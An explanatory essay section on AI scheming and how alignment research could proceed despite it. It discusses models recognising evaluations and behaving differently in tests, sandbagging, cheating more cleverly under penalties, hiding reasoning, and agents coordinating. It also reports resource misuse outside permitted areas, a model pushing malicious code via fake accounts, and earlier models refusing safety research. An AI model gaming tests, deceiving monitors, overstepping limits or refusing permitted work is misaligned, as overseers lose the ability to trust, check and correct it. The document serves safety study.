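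### When models suspect a test

Nearly all evidence about scheming comes from tests, so it matters whether models recognise them. In UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, though it did not necessarily believe this or act on it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a stricter Anthropic measure, which counts only audits where the model's internal signals linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little idea of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

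Testing can make models look better or worse. It made them look worse in OpenAI's study of whether six models respect warnings. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being tested in 57–84% of test cases and 5–24% of real ones. They respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in tests than in real work, seemingly because they often guessed wrongly what the test was for. Models that guessed correctly respected the warning 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions and that they should therefore ignore the warning.

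A schemer would try to work out what the testers wanted to see, and this result shows how much a correct guess can improve a model's score.

This makes the recent improvement in Anthropic's models hard to interpret. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that in a November test with deliberately weak barriers, Mythos 5 misused resources outside its permitted area in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 in 0.6–1.6%. The drop may be partly because newer models are better at recognizing tests, which may also partly explain how Opus 5.5 behaved in the replays of the Mythos 5 attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better in those replays because of training or because they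 recognized the test.

### Hoping that scheming doesn't arise

Carlsmith describes three ways to get safe alignment research even though scheming is possible. Scheming might not arise in the systems that do the research, developers might detect or prevent it, or they might get good work from models that scheme.

Carlsmith thinks a system can scheme only if it understands its own situation, plans ahead, and has long-term goals about the state of the world. Alignment research may not require all of these. Although the field has a long-term goal, an agent running one experiment can aim just to finish it, and may not need to know much about the company it works for. Some reply that any AI able to do serious science would be a schemer by default. He notes that this view makes strong predictions about what science non-schemers can do. Chen and colleagues' agents are mild evidence against it, since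 they did much useful research with no sign of a hidden aim, though their work fell well short of the best human science.

This hope depends on the agents becoming better researchers without developing the full combination. Their situational awareness is clearly increasing, and the agents on ExploitGym planned over days. Long-term goals are the part of the combination that nobody has yet seen in ordinary use.

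Direct tests are fairly encouraging. UK AISI found no model that sabotaged safety research unprompted. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help with such research, though earlier models often did. When the institute placed models partway through an act of sabotage, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. The institute adds that models' growing awareness of being tested limits what it can conclude.

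### Detecting or preventing it

If scheming does arise, developers need evidence that the schemer can't manipulate. A schemer that recognizes tests can be much harder to catch. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of the situations where it doesn't suspect a test. If it never suspected one, testers would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs and behaves well in those, its misbehavior rate in testing falls to 0.04%, and testers need about 7,500 runs. Inexpensive automated testing makes that many runs feasible. But more runs wouldn't help if a cautious schemer waited for an opportunity worth the risk, as it might, because no test could safely offer one.

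Redwood Research suggests measuring the abilities that would let a model escape detection, such as noticing oversight and controlling what its written reasoning reveals. If a model lacks these abilities, developers could trust a test that finds no misbehavior. This seems a better basis for confidence than the test result alone, but only while the abilities stay weak. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are getting weaker, some faster than they had expected. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Axios has also reported, from anonymous sources, that some unreleased models at the two companies hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations in safety tests, though outsiders can't judge how serious those cases were.

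Prevention also requires training that removes a model's bad aims without teaching it to hide them. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warn that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly. A developer who trains against everything the monitor flags may therefore lower the cheating rate but make the monitor less useful.

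Carlsmith hopes that AI systems that are not yet top-level researchers can do much of the work on detection. For example, agents could search for monitoring methods that catch models deliberately trained to misbehave, a task whose results can be scored.

### Getting useful work from schemers

Carlsmith calls the remaining option scary and says that a developer who seems headed for it should first look for another plan, such as slowing down. The option requires developers to be able to verify that the research is good and free of sabotage, get the agents' best work, and prevent them from doing other dangerous things, such as escaping from the company's computers or manipulating its staff.

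Verification is most realistic for experiments and formal proofs. Developers can rerun an experiment or have a proof checker confirm a theorem, whoever produced it. For conceptual research, they would have to judge arguments from an AI that may be trying to mislead them, so Carlsmith is less hopeful about getting that work from scheming AIs.

Carlsmith discusses the hypothesis that AIs won't be able to sandbag, or deliberately hold back, on tasks whose results people can check. If a score shows how good each attempt was, developers can train the agent towards better attempts, which makes holding back harder to sustain. Comparing models gives another check, since a model that does well at capability research but oddly badly at alignment research deserves suspicion. This check requires that the models don't coordinate, but the agents on ExploitGym coordinated even though OpenAI had tried to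 keep them apart.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic treats "diffuse sandbagging", or underperformance spread over many tasks, as a separate threat. The company considers catastrophic harm from it likely to be mitigated, but lists as a limitation of the report that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes. Diffuse sandbagging would be hard to see in any single result. If agents slowed alignment research by 20%, the developer would probably attribute the delay to the difficulty of the subject.

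Carlsmith would use schemers only until their work made it possible to rule out scheming in the systems that replace them. A developer would therefore most need their help with research on detecting scheming, which they would have the strongest reason to sabotage.
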